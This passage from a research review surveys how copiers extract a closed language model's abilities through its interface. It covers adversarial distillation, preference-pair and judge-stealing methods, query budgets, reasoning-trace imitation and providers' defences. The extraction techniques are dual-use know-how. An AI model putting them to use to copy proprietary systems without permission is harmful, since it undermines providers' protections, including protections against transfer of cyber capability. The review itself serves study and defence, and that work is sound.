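Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trace some of this instability to the discriminator going out of date each time the student improves. They show that an ideal discriminator's score for a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving that reply to the student's, plus a constant. If the teacher gives a short answer 80% of the time and a rambling one 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse, the short answer should score log 16 = 2.77 points more than the rambling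 one. Once the student gives each answer half the time, the difference should be only log 4 = 1.39.

Their solution is to train the discriminator on a mixture of new and recent student replies, while the student still learns only from its new ones. They reused GPT-5 replies released with GAD and sent the teacher no further queries. Adding the recent replies improved average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two students, three judge models and four sets of chat questions.

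### Learning from pairs of replies

SODA removes the discriminator altogether. Chen and colleagues argue that a small model's replies are almost always worse than a frontier model's, so pairing the two gives a ready-made set of good and bad examples. They collect one reply to each prompt from the untrained student, fine-tune it briefly on the teacher's replies, and then train it to prefer the teacher's reply, y⁺, to its own old one, y⁻. The loss comes from an existing technique called direct preference optimisation:

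−log σ(β × [log(q_θ(y⁺ | x) / q_w(y⁺ | x)) − log(q_θ(y⁻ | x) / q_w(y⁻ | x))])

Here q_w is the student after the brief fine-tuning, and β controls how closely the student stays to it. The loss falls when the teacher's reply becomes more likely relative to that starting point, or when the student's old reply becomes less likely. Plain imitation only trains the student to make the teacher's reply more likely. Chen and colleagues use the student's own replies as bad examples because training against mistakes it would never make wastes effort.

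Chen and colleagues report that SODA matched or beat GAD and other methods in 15 of 16 comparisons, trained ten times as fast as GAD, and used 27% less peak memory. The student's old replies become less informative as it changes, since it may no longer make the same mistakes. SODA also assumes that the teacher's reply is better than the student's. If the teacher gets a question wrong and the student gets it right, training pushes the student towards the wrong answer.

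LoRD (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses pairs, but keeps producing new ones. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, the current student writes two candidate replies to each question. Training uses the teacher's reply as a guide to which candidate to favor, and widens the gap between the two candidates' probabilities. The student can therefore learn from text close to what it would write anyway, without reproducing the teacher's exact words.

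### Using the teacher as a grader

A copier can also ask the teacher to judge the student's attempts and use the judgments as rewards. Ma and colleagues mention two variants. OVD uses scores that the teacher gives in words, and ROPD builds a separate list of marking criteria for each prompt.

Like DAgger, grading gives feedback on what the student did, but a score doesn't show what the student should have done instead. Grading can also use up the query budget quickly. If the student writes eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts, grading them one at a time takes 8,000 queries per round, compared with 1,000 to collect the teacher's own answers once.

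Copying the grader might avoid this cost. Developers already use language models to score other models' replies, both for testing and to provide rewards in training. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied this judging ability from several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, into much smaller ones.

JudgeStealer starts with questions that each have three candidate replies from a pool of 25 language models. The teacher gives each reply a score from 1 to 10. Three scores, say 8, 5 and 5, also show how the replies compare in pairs and how all three rank, so the copier gets training data for comparisons and rankings without further queries. Sun and colleagues checked the comparisons derived from scores against the teachers' direct comparisons of two replies and found 88.7% agreement on average.

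The student's predictions help determine which questions to ask. JudgeStealer favours questions that differ from earlier ones, produce uncertain score predictions from the student, or expose a bias. It tests for bias by adding empty padding to a reply or swapping the order of two replies, neither of which should change the verdict. The training target also gives some probability to neighbouring scores, so predicting 7 when the teacher gave 8 counts as a smaller error than predicting 2.

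The baseline chose questions at random and asked the teacher, GPT-5.4, separately for scores, comparisons and rankings. On one of the two data sets, with 600 queries, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the teacher as follows.

| Agreement with GPT-5.4 | Baseline | JudgeStealer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| Score within one point | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Better of two replies | 56.3% | 77.1% |
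| Full ranking of three | 63.0% | 63.5% |

The paper's headline scoring accuracy of 73.3% comes from a different teacher, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and counts any score within one point as correct. Exact agreement with that teacher was 54.0%. Careful selection of questions contributed little to the results in the table, since random selection with everything else unchanged lowered exact agreement only from 38.3% to 37.4%. Leaving out the final round of training, which combines scores, comparisons and rankings, lowered it to 27.3%.

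All these figures measure fidelity, so a student gets credit for repeating the teacher's bad judgements. Two competent judges would often agree without any copying, but Sun and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed with the teacher before training. The missing baseline matters especially for their largest student, which has 32 billion parameters and picked the same reply as GPT-5.4 in about 90% of comparisons. Some of that agreement probably came from the student's own ability to judge.

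### Six methods with the same teacher

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the teachers, students and queries differ. Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student for all six methods, with 1,000 queries per method. Accuracy is the average over six tests, and fidelity is the text similarity score introduced earlier.

| Method | What the student trains on | Accuracy | Fidelity |
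|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Pairs of teacher and student replies | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD (plain imitation) | Teacher's replies | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Answers extracted from teacher's replies | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Teacher's replies, including to follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Teacher's replies and student's candidates | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Student's replies, scored by a discriminator | 55.80% | 0.148 |

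These results do not show that any ability passed from teacher to student. Neither the table nor the appendix gives the teacher's score or the student's score before copying. The student was already trained to follow instructions and might have scored about 61% without any copying. In that case, the three best methods would not have improved the student, and the others would have made it worse.

The table does allow a comparison between methods. Their order by fidelity matches their order by accuracy, except for Model Leeching and QEDKS, the pair compared earlier on extracted answers and complete replies. The more elaborate methods gained little or nothing over plain imitation, and SODA's lead of 0.02 points is far too small to be meaningful.

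GAD's low average comes mainly from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where it scored 35.1% against 58.6% for plain imitation. In school mathematics, GAD scored highest of the six methods, at 86.1%. For MMLU, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities the student gave to each option instead of having it write an answer, so the drop may reflect disturbed probabilities more than lost knowledge. The GAD student's writing had also deteriorated, with repeats making up an average of 56% of the four-word sequences in its replies, compared with 12% for plain imitation.

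This is weak evidence against GAD as its inventors used it, since they had 200 times as many prompts. The SODA test also differed from the original because Liu and colleagues took the bad examples from a student that had already learned from the teacher, which probably reduced the contrast between good and bad replies. But the benchmark does suggest that a copier with only 1,000 queries has little reason to choose a complicated method.

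More queries didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues tested four of the methods with three budgets:

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% |
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% |

Only SODA improved with each increase in the query budget, and by less than a percentage point in total. With plain imitation, fidelity fell from 0.337 at 1,000 queries to 0.139 at 10,000, and the share of repeated sequences rose to 46%. More of the teacher's text seems unlikely by itself to make a student less like the teacher. Liu and colleagues did not tune the size or strength of the added matrices for each budget, so part of the decline may come from the training set-up.

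## Do imitators gain ability or only the teacher's style?

The first attempts to copy language models clearly transferred ability, but each target model did only one narrow task. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied services based on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. In their experiments, the provider trained BERT further on one task and returned the model's answers to queries. The copier trained the same public model on those answers, without any real examples of the task.

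Many of the queries were gibberish. One set was random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, while another used real Wikipedia text. For question answering, the researchers made questions by putting a word such as "what" in front of random words from the passage.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Teacher | Student, Wikipedia text | Student, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
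| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (word overlap with the correct answer) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |

These queries can't have taught the student much about language. Even on made-up questions where five versions of the teacher agreed, human annotators gave the same answer only about 23% of the time. Krishna and colleagues also tried a small student network that started with only a table of word meanings. It scored 79.5 after learning from the teacher's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 with made-up questions about Wikipedia passages. The BERT student, which had already been trained on a great deal of text, scored 86.1 with the same made-up questions. It seems the BERT student already had most of the understanding it needed, and the teacher's answers showed it which task to do.

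### The cheap chatbots of 2023

Copying a chatbot is harder because the student has to handle almost any request. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built Alpaca by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and replies. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote both the instructions, guided by 175 human-written examples, and the replies. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared replies from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to its teacher's 89. Taori and colleagues warned that Alpaca often made things up, as when it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

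Later the same month, LMSYS, a group of university researchers, released *Vicuna* (2023). They spent around $300 training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 then graded both models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's (638 against 693), which is the source of the claim that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

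That percentage makes the gap look smaller than it was. In a separate comparison, LLaMA scored 513 before any imitation training, which is 74% of ChatGPT's total. The grades also depended on the opponent, since Vicuna's total was 694 when GPT-4 compared it with LLaMA. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and acknowledged that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics, and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on those subjects.

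### The case that imitation was a false promise

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained three student models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The broad data set combined about 50,000 shared ChatGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 examples from public chat servers.

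About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' replies to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving these ratings, and ratings by GPT-4 followed the same pattern.

Tests with fixed answers gave a very different result. The students trained on the broad data did no better than before on general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. Adding more data did not help, but starting from a larger LLaMA model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge, and they measured that style directly:

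| Measure of style | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows how often ChatGPT matched its own earlier reply, which is the practical maximum. The student came close to it on two of the three measures. In one example, both models explained the difference between two machine learning algorithms with an introduction, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the errors.

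Narrow imitation worked better. Gudibande and colleagues showed ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and had it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The students trained on these did much better on the test than those trained on general conversations:

| Student | Before | After broad conversations | After 6,000 similar questions | ChatGPT | Share recovered, broad | Share recovered, narrow |
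|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −0.50 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA, 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −0.45 | 0.64 |

The 6,000 questions probably did not contain enough of the tested facts to explain this improvement. The test accepts only exact matches, and the answers in the narrow data were a few words long, so the student models may have mainly learned to give short answers using facts they already had. This would also explain part of the decline after training on conversations, which Gudibande and colleagues attribute to a conflict between conversational data and the tests. If so, the table exaggerates both the success of narrow imitation and the damage from broad imitation.

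Gudibande and colleagues favour the view that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, its initial training on vast amounts of text, and that fine-tuning only helps it use that knowledge. Their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of a pretraining set. They suggest that imitating a more knowledgeable teacher could do harm, because a student that has to reproduce facts it doesn't know learns to guess.

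The experiment was narrower than its title suggests. It used only one teacher and did not include a comparison group of students trained on their own answers. The researchers removed rating prompts that closely resembled the training data, but could not rule out that ChatGPT had seen the benchmark questions, which would have inflated the gap. They used only supervised fine-tuning, and acknowledged that better-chosen queries or reinforcement learning might work better. The result is also dated, because all three students were weak by later standards and ChatGPT's replies contained no long reasoning traces.

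### Reasoning models change the picture

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning. An early version, R1-Zero, had no example solutions to imitate and received rewards for correct final answers and following a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed R1, then used the finished model as a teacher for several smaller models.

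The student with 32 billion parameters learned from about 800,000 examples, according to the comparison of models in *s1*. It can be compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size and family:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distilled 32B model | DeepSeek-R1 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 0.86 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 84.0% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 0.77 |
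| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 49.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 0.58 |

Style can't explain gains like these. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score, and a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a small model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled models did better than a small model given the same reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a model can only learn from rewards if it sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek used the GRPO algorithm with 16 attempts at each problem. If a weak model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in about 85% of rounds, and the rewards for correctness can't then show which attempt was better. A distilled student can learn from the teacher's solution even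 when all its own attempts would fail.

However, DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it didn't have to work around query limits or hidden reasoning traces. The scores for both R1 and the distilled model are also DeepSeek's own. The results show how much ability a student model can gain from its teacher's text under good conditions, which an outsider copying a closed service may not have.

Smaller data sets also produced large gains. *s1* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model in 26 minutes, using 16 specialised processors. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, in which the software stops the model from finishing and adds the word "Wait" so that it keeps working. The Google teacher model scored 60.0%.

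Two other models in the same comparison, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, learned from public datasets of 17,000 examples. The table below uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score of 26.7% as the starting point for all four students and leaves out budget forcing.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Student's AIME score | Teacher's AIME score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 0.71 |
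| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.70 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% | 0.86 |

The first three students recovered almost the same share of their teachers' performance, though the teachers differed greatly in strength, so students of stronger teachers did better. This would be surprising if imitation only brought out a fixed ability in the student. But one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the students were trained on different questions, so the close agreement between the shares is partly luck. Sky-T1 scored 82.4% on MATH500, slightly below the Qwen model.

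On the science test, GPQA Diamond, by contrast, a stronger teacher made hardly any difference. Sky-T1's teacher scored 54.5% and Bespoke-32B's teacher, R1, scored 71.5%, but the students themselves scored 56.8% and 58.1%. Both students, along with s1 at 56.6%, were well above the Qwen model's 49.0%. The students may have picked up a habit of working carefully, which helps with any question, but not the additional science that R1 knew. That would fit Gudibande and colleagues' view that knowledge is hard to pass on through a modest amount of fine-tuning.

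### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

If imitation only brings out abilities the student already had, a copier can't get far beyond what its base model has already learned. But a strong teacher could make up for a weak base model if imitation teaches new abilities.

The results of *s1* are often easier to explain if training brought out ability the student already had. A thousand examples seem far too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, and a grading model judged only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions correct. The team deliberately kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. The student probably learned to write out long solutions, check them and try again, using mathematics it had learned in pretraining.

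But when the team chose the thousand examples at random, or only for length or variety, AIME scores were around 30% lower on average. That doesn't refute the explanation, since some examples may be better at bringing out an ability, but it does mean the student needed more than a hint to write longer answers.

A more direct test is to let the untrained student try each problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

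1 − (1 − p)^k

A student model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If imitation raises its success rate to 60%, the training has made an existing ability more reliable. A student that failed in thousands of attempts before training but succeeds afterward has probably learned something new.

In a related test, the *s1* team sampled the original Qwen model up to 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, but this method still scored below the trained student. Majority voting can miss an ability that is present. If 2 of 64 attempts reach the right answer and 20 give the same wrong one, voting selects the wrong one. So the test shows that imitation helped more than repeated sampling and voting, but not that the original model was unable to produce the student's correct solutions.

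The distinction also becomes less clear in long tasks. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the student gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole solution only 2.8% of the time. If imitation raises the success rate per step to 95%, the student completes it 60% of the time. That is a large gain in measured capability, even though the student could already do each step some of the time.

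Style and ability also overlap more in reasoning models than they did in the imitation models of 2023. Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied the format of its finished answers, such as neat lists, which doesn't make an answer more accurate. Models trained on the outputs of R1 and Gemini copied how those models write out their reasoning, including checking results and starting again after a mistake. These habits are part of the teacher's style, but they also make the final answer more likely to be right.

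### Evidence from 2026

Diao and colleagues provide a more recent test in a paper about a defence against copying, which includes students trained on undefended replies. The teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from 2026, with its reasoning mode switched off. It answered practice questions from the same collections as the two mathematics tests, each in ten wordings, and a separate set of programming questions.

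The paper gives no scores for the teacher, so the exact share of the gap recovered is unknown. But the teacher can't score more than 100%, and using that figure gives the smallest possible share:

| Test | Student | Before | After | Smallest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 0.65 |
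| MATH, competition mathematics | Llama 3.1, 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 0.17 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 0.28 |
| HumanEval, programming | Qwen2.5, 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 0.35 |

The gains are large, but the starting scores probably understate what the students could do. The students were pretrained models, and Diao and colleagues tested them without worked examples, which they acknowledge produced lower baselines than in earlier work. In the first two rows, DeepSeek-Math started 20 points behind Llama on school mathematics and ended level with it, which suggests that its starting score was low partly because it didn't answer in the expected form.

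Learning the expected form of an answer can't account for all of the improvement. Another Llama student learned from replies by the same teacher that were individually just as good but less varied. It could have picked up the form equally well, yet it reached only 62.7% on GSM8K, compared with 73.4% for the student that learned from more varied replies. The difference of about 11 points must have come from something else in the more varied solutions.

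The benchmark by Liu and colleagues compares plain imitation of the teacher's complete replies with Model Leeching, which trains the student on extracted answers and so shows it much less of the teacher's style. On the general knowledge test MMLU, the student scored 63.4% with Model Leeching and 58.6% with plain imitation. In school mathematics, plain imitation did better, with 84.8% against 77.5%. The teacher's full text seems to have helped where it showed the steps of a solution, but not where the student only had to pick the right option. Neither result proves that the student gained ability, however, without its score before training.

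The clearest 2026 figure for the share recovered is still 0.96, from Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Exposure to the practice questions alone can't explain it, since the students without written solutions recovered much less. But teacher and student began as the same model, so the student was certainly capable of learning the skill.

None of these experiments fully separates the teacher's contribution from the student's own ability. The most useful control would be to train the same student on its own correct solutions to the same questions. If it improved just as much, the teacher would have added little. Neither Diao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included this control. DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning on a small model comes closest, because that model learned from its own successes and still did worse than the distilled models.

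It would also help to compare students trained by a weak teacher with students trained by a strong one. If both groups improved equally, the teacher's ability would matter less than the practice. Diao and colleagues used only one language teacher, as did Liu and colleagues. The comparison of 32-billion-parameter models above includes different teachers, but the models' developers also chose different training questions.

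Overlap between training and test questions is easier to control, at least in the copier's own data. Liu and colleagues kept the two apart, and the *s1* team removed examples that shared a run of eight words with a test question. Diao and colleagues used separate practice and test sets but describe no further check. Such filtering doesn't cover the student's pretraining data. The AIME 2024 problems, for example, had been public for almost a year when *s1* appeared. A student pretrained on a problem and its solution might need only a little more training to reproduce the answer, and the rise in its score would look the same as a gain in mathematical ability.

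## What decides how much of a capability the student acquires?

How much of a capability the student acquires depends on the student model and the questions, which the copier chooses, and on how much of the teacher's output the provider lets customers see. Researchers have measured the effect of the student model most precisely, at least for models trained from scratch.

### The student's size and training

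Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of text. They judged each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in real text. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, L_S:

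L_S = L_T + G × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from the teacher. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

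Everything after L_T measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. A larger student or more text shrinks the part in brackets. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises G, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.3 and 2.1, and the same small student's loss is higher than theirs by 0.20, 0.42 and 0.72. The student then has a loss of 2.80, 2.72 or 2.82, so it does worst when it learns from the best teacher.

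Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues saw it in their experiments, and in every case the student's predictions differed more from the teacher's as the teacher improved. They attribute the gap to a difference in learning capacity, which depends on both a model's size and how well it can be trained. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot should therefore produce equally good students if the two teachers have the same loss. The best teacher for a larger student is also a stronger one.

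Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training with the same resources only when two conditions hold. First, the amount of text or computing used to train the student must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does as well or better, because the student keeps learning from real text and isn't limited by its teacher. Second, the teacher must already exist or have uses besides training this student.

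Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a trained one takes about two. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters computes its probabilities for all of them. Training the student takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and running the teacher takes about 2.8 × 10²⁰. Training the teacher on 140 billion tokens would add about 58.8 × 10²⁰, or 94% of the total. A copier avoids that computation because the provider has already trained the teacher.

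The formula predicted losses to within about 1% in these experiments, but its numbers don't apply directly to copying through an interface. The students were trained from scratch using the teacher's probability for every possible token, whereas a copier usually starts with a trained model and gets only text.

A similar gap can appear when students learn from written reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. These models did significantly better when trained on a mix of long and short traces, or on a mix of traces from a large teacher and a smaller one.

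Figures in *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) partly support this. The two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, answered the same questions with similar accuracy, but gpt-oss's traces were about half as long. The table gives the students' average accuracy after full fine-tuning on complete traces.

| Student | Taught by Qwen3.5-397B (longer traces) | Taught by gpt-oss-120B (shorter traces) |
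|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 81.5% | 84.4% |

The two weakest students did about four points better with gpt-oss, the less wordy teacher, while the strongest student did equally well with both. The 20-billion-parameter student also did better with gpt-oss, but it belongs to the same model family, which may have helped. Some of the difference probably comes from unfinished answers. Griot and colleagues limited the students' output to 8,192 tokens, and students trained on complete traces hit that limit on up to 15.4% of questions. The 0.8B and Llama students of the Qwen teacher hit it most often.

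Size explains only part of the variation in the table's scores. The 8B Llama and 9B Qwen students are nearly the same size, yet their scores differ by 11 to 15 points, and the 9B model outscores the 20B one. These are final scores, though, and much of the difference probably existed before distillation.

### Which tasks the queries cover

The copier's questions determine what the student gets to practise. If the questions and the student's later work contain different mixtures of tasks, a simple inequality limits how much worse the student can do:

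error rate in use ≤ C × error rate on requests like the queries

C is the largest factor by which any kind of request is more common in use than among the queries. Suppose the student fails on 1% of requests like the queries, and 1% of the queries were about coding. For a customer who only asks for code, coding is 100 times as common, so C is 100 and the limit on the failure rate is 100%. The student would fail this customer every time if all its failures were in coding. If 20% of the queries had been about coding, C would be 5 and the student could fail at most 5% of the time. If a task is missing from the queries, the inequality doesn't limit how often the student fails at it.

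Students usually generalise better than this worst case, but they can still do badly on tasks that the queries don't cover well. Gudibande and colleagues' ChatGPT imitators got better at recalling Wikipedia facts after training on 6,000 similar questions, but worse at it after training on ordinary conversations. The training data also needs to cover the steps within an answer. In Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment, students that never saw the teacher's written solutions recovered much less of the gap than those that did.

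High average scores can hide uneven coverage. About 90% of Griot and colleagues' training questions came from two collections, one of algebra problems and one of medical exam questions. The averages in the table above combine tests related to that material with less familiar ones, such as common-sense reasoning and the humanities, so they may be a poor guide to how well a student would do in, for example, law.

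A strong teacher can also add little when the training data covers a narrow subject. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a model trained for financial reasoning on its own output reached the same score as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. This suggests that practice with financial questions mattered more than the teacher's strength. The researchers work for CTGT, which sells AI to the finance industry, but they released their models, data and tests for others to check.

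Narrow coverage may be enough for a copier who wants one skill. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, based on a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes distillation as a way to concentrate chosen skills in smaller, cheaper systems. Distillation does not pass on everything the teacher can do.

Zhu Wenjia, who works on language model training at ByteDance, said in a December 2026 talk that small models may do well on everyday tasks but have a low ceiling on rare ones (IT之家, *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”*, 2026). He also argued that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly raises a model's abilities, which makes it hard to tell how good its pretraining was. Zhu was defending ByteDance's decision not to rely on distillation, so he had reason to stress its drawbacks.

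### What the teacher shows

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much additional cyber capability a student gains from exact reasoning traces, which customers don't see. The teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. Another had access to the exact traces.

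The student with the exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning, according to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning, that student led only at the largest inference budget tested (the most computing a model could use while answering), and the student that had learned from the visible material led at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably for the exact traces, reporting that their advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets".

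OpenAI has an interest in this question because it hides its models' reasoning from customers and was announcing stronger protection for it. It concluded that protecting the reasoning traces may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The result after reinforcement learning supports that conclusion less well than the earlier result does, so OpenAI's decision to report it counts in the study's favour. But the two news reports give only the success rates of attacks on OpenAI's safeguards and no scores for the students, so the size of either lead is unclear. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning as "lightweight". If so, longer training might change the result again.

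One possible explanation is that a student trained on exact traces learns to reason at length, which helps only if the token limit is high enough for it to finish. Suppose it needs 20,000 tokens for a problem that a student trained on summaries attempts in 5,000. With a limit of 8,000, only the student trained on summaries can give an answer, even if the other student's method is better. Reinforcement learning might also let the student trained on summaries discover some of the steps they left out.

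Griot and colleagues made a similar comparison with open-weight teachers and more ordinary tests. They asked other models to shorten the teachers' traces but keep the essential steps. One of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, cut the Qwen teacher's traces to an average of 14% of their original length. The next table shows the results for students that learned from this teacher with LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. The last column shows how much of the benefit of complete traces over answers alone remained after shortening.

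| Student | Answers only | Shortened traces | Complete traces | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 39.0% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 59.0% | 62.0% | 65.7% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.2% | 0.60 |

Every student, including the 0.8B one, reached its highest accuracy with complete traces, for both teachers and both kinds of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' results might suggest that such a small model would learn better from shorter reasoning. Long traces may have been easier to learn from here because Griot and colleagues used only traces that ended in a correct answer, and many of their questions were fairly easy. The accuracy lost by shortening the traces did not rise or fall steadily with the student's size.

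How the traces were shortened mattered for some students. Griot and colleagues also tried cutting off the original traces to match the length of the most heavily shortened ones. The 0.8B student with LoRA and the Llama student did substantially worse with the cut-off traces than with the rewritten versions, while the two larger students did about as well with either. A good summary can therefore preserve much of what a student needs, though one written for customers may leave out more than one written for training.

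Students trained on shorter traces also wrote 3 to 19 times less when answering. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI's student trained on summaries did better at small inference budgets because it reached an answer sooner. This saving isn't guaranteed, however, as *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that students trained on compressed versions of long traces kept much of their wordy style.

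Summaries can also be enough for a large gain when the teacher is a closed model. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on records of stronger agents at work. They left the student's reasoning space empty during training but let it reason in its own way during testing. An added penalty kept it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In AppWorld, one of their tests, agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps.

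| What the student learned from | Success on AppWorld |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 7% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 18% |
| Those actions and short summaries of the reasoning | 35% |
| Visible outputs and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% |

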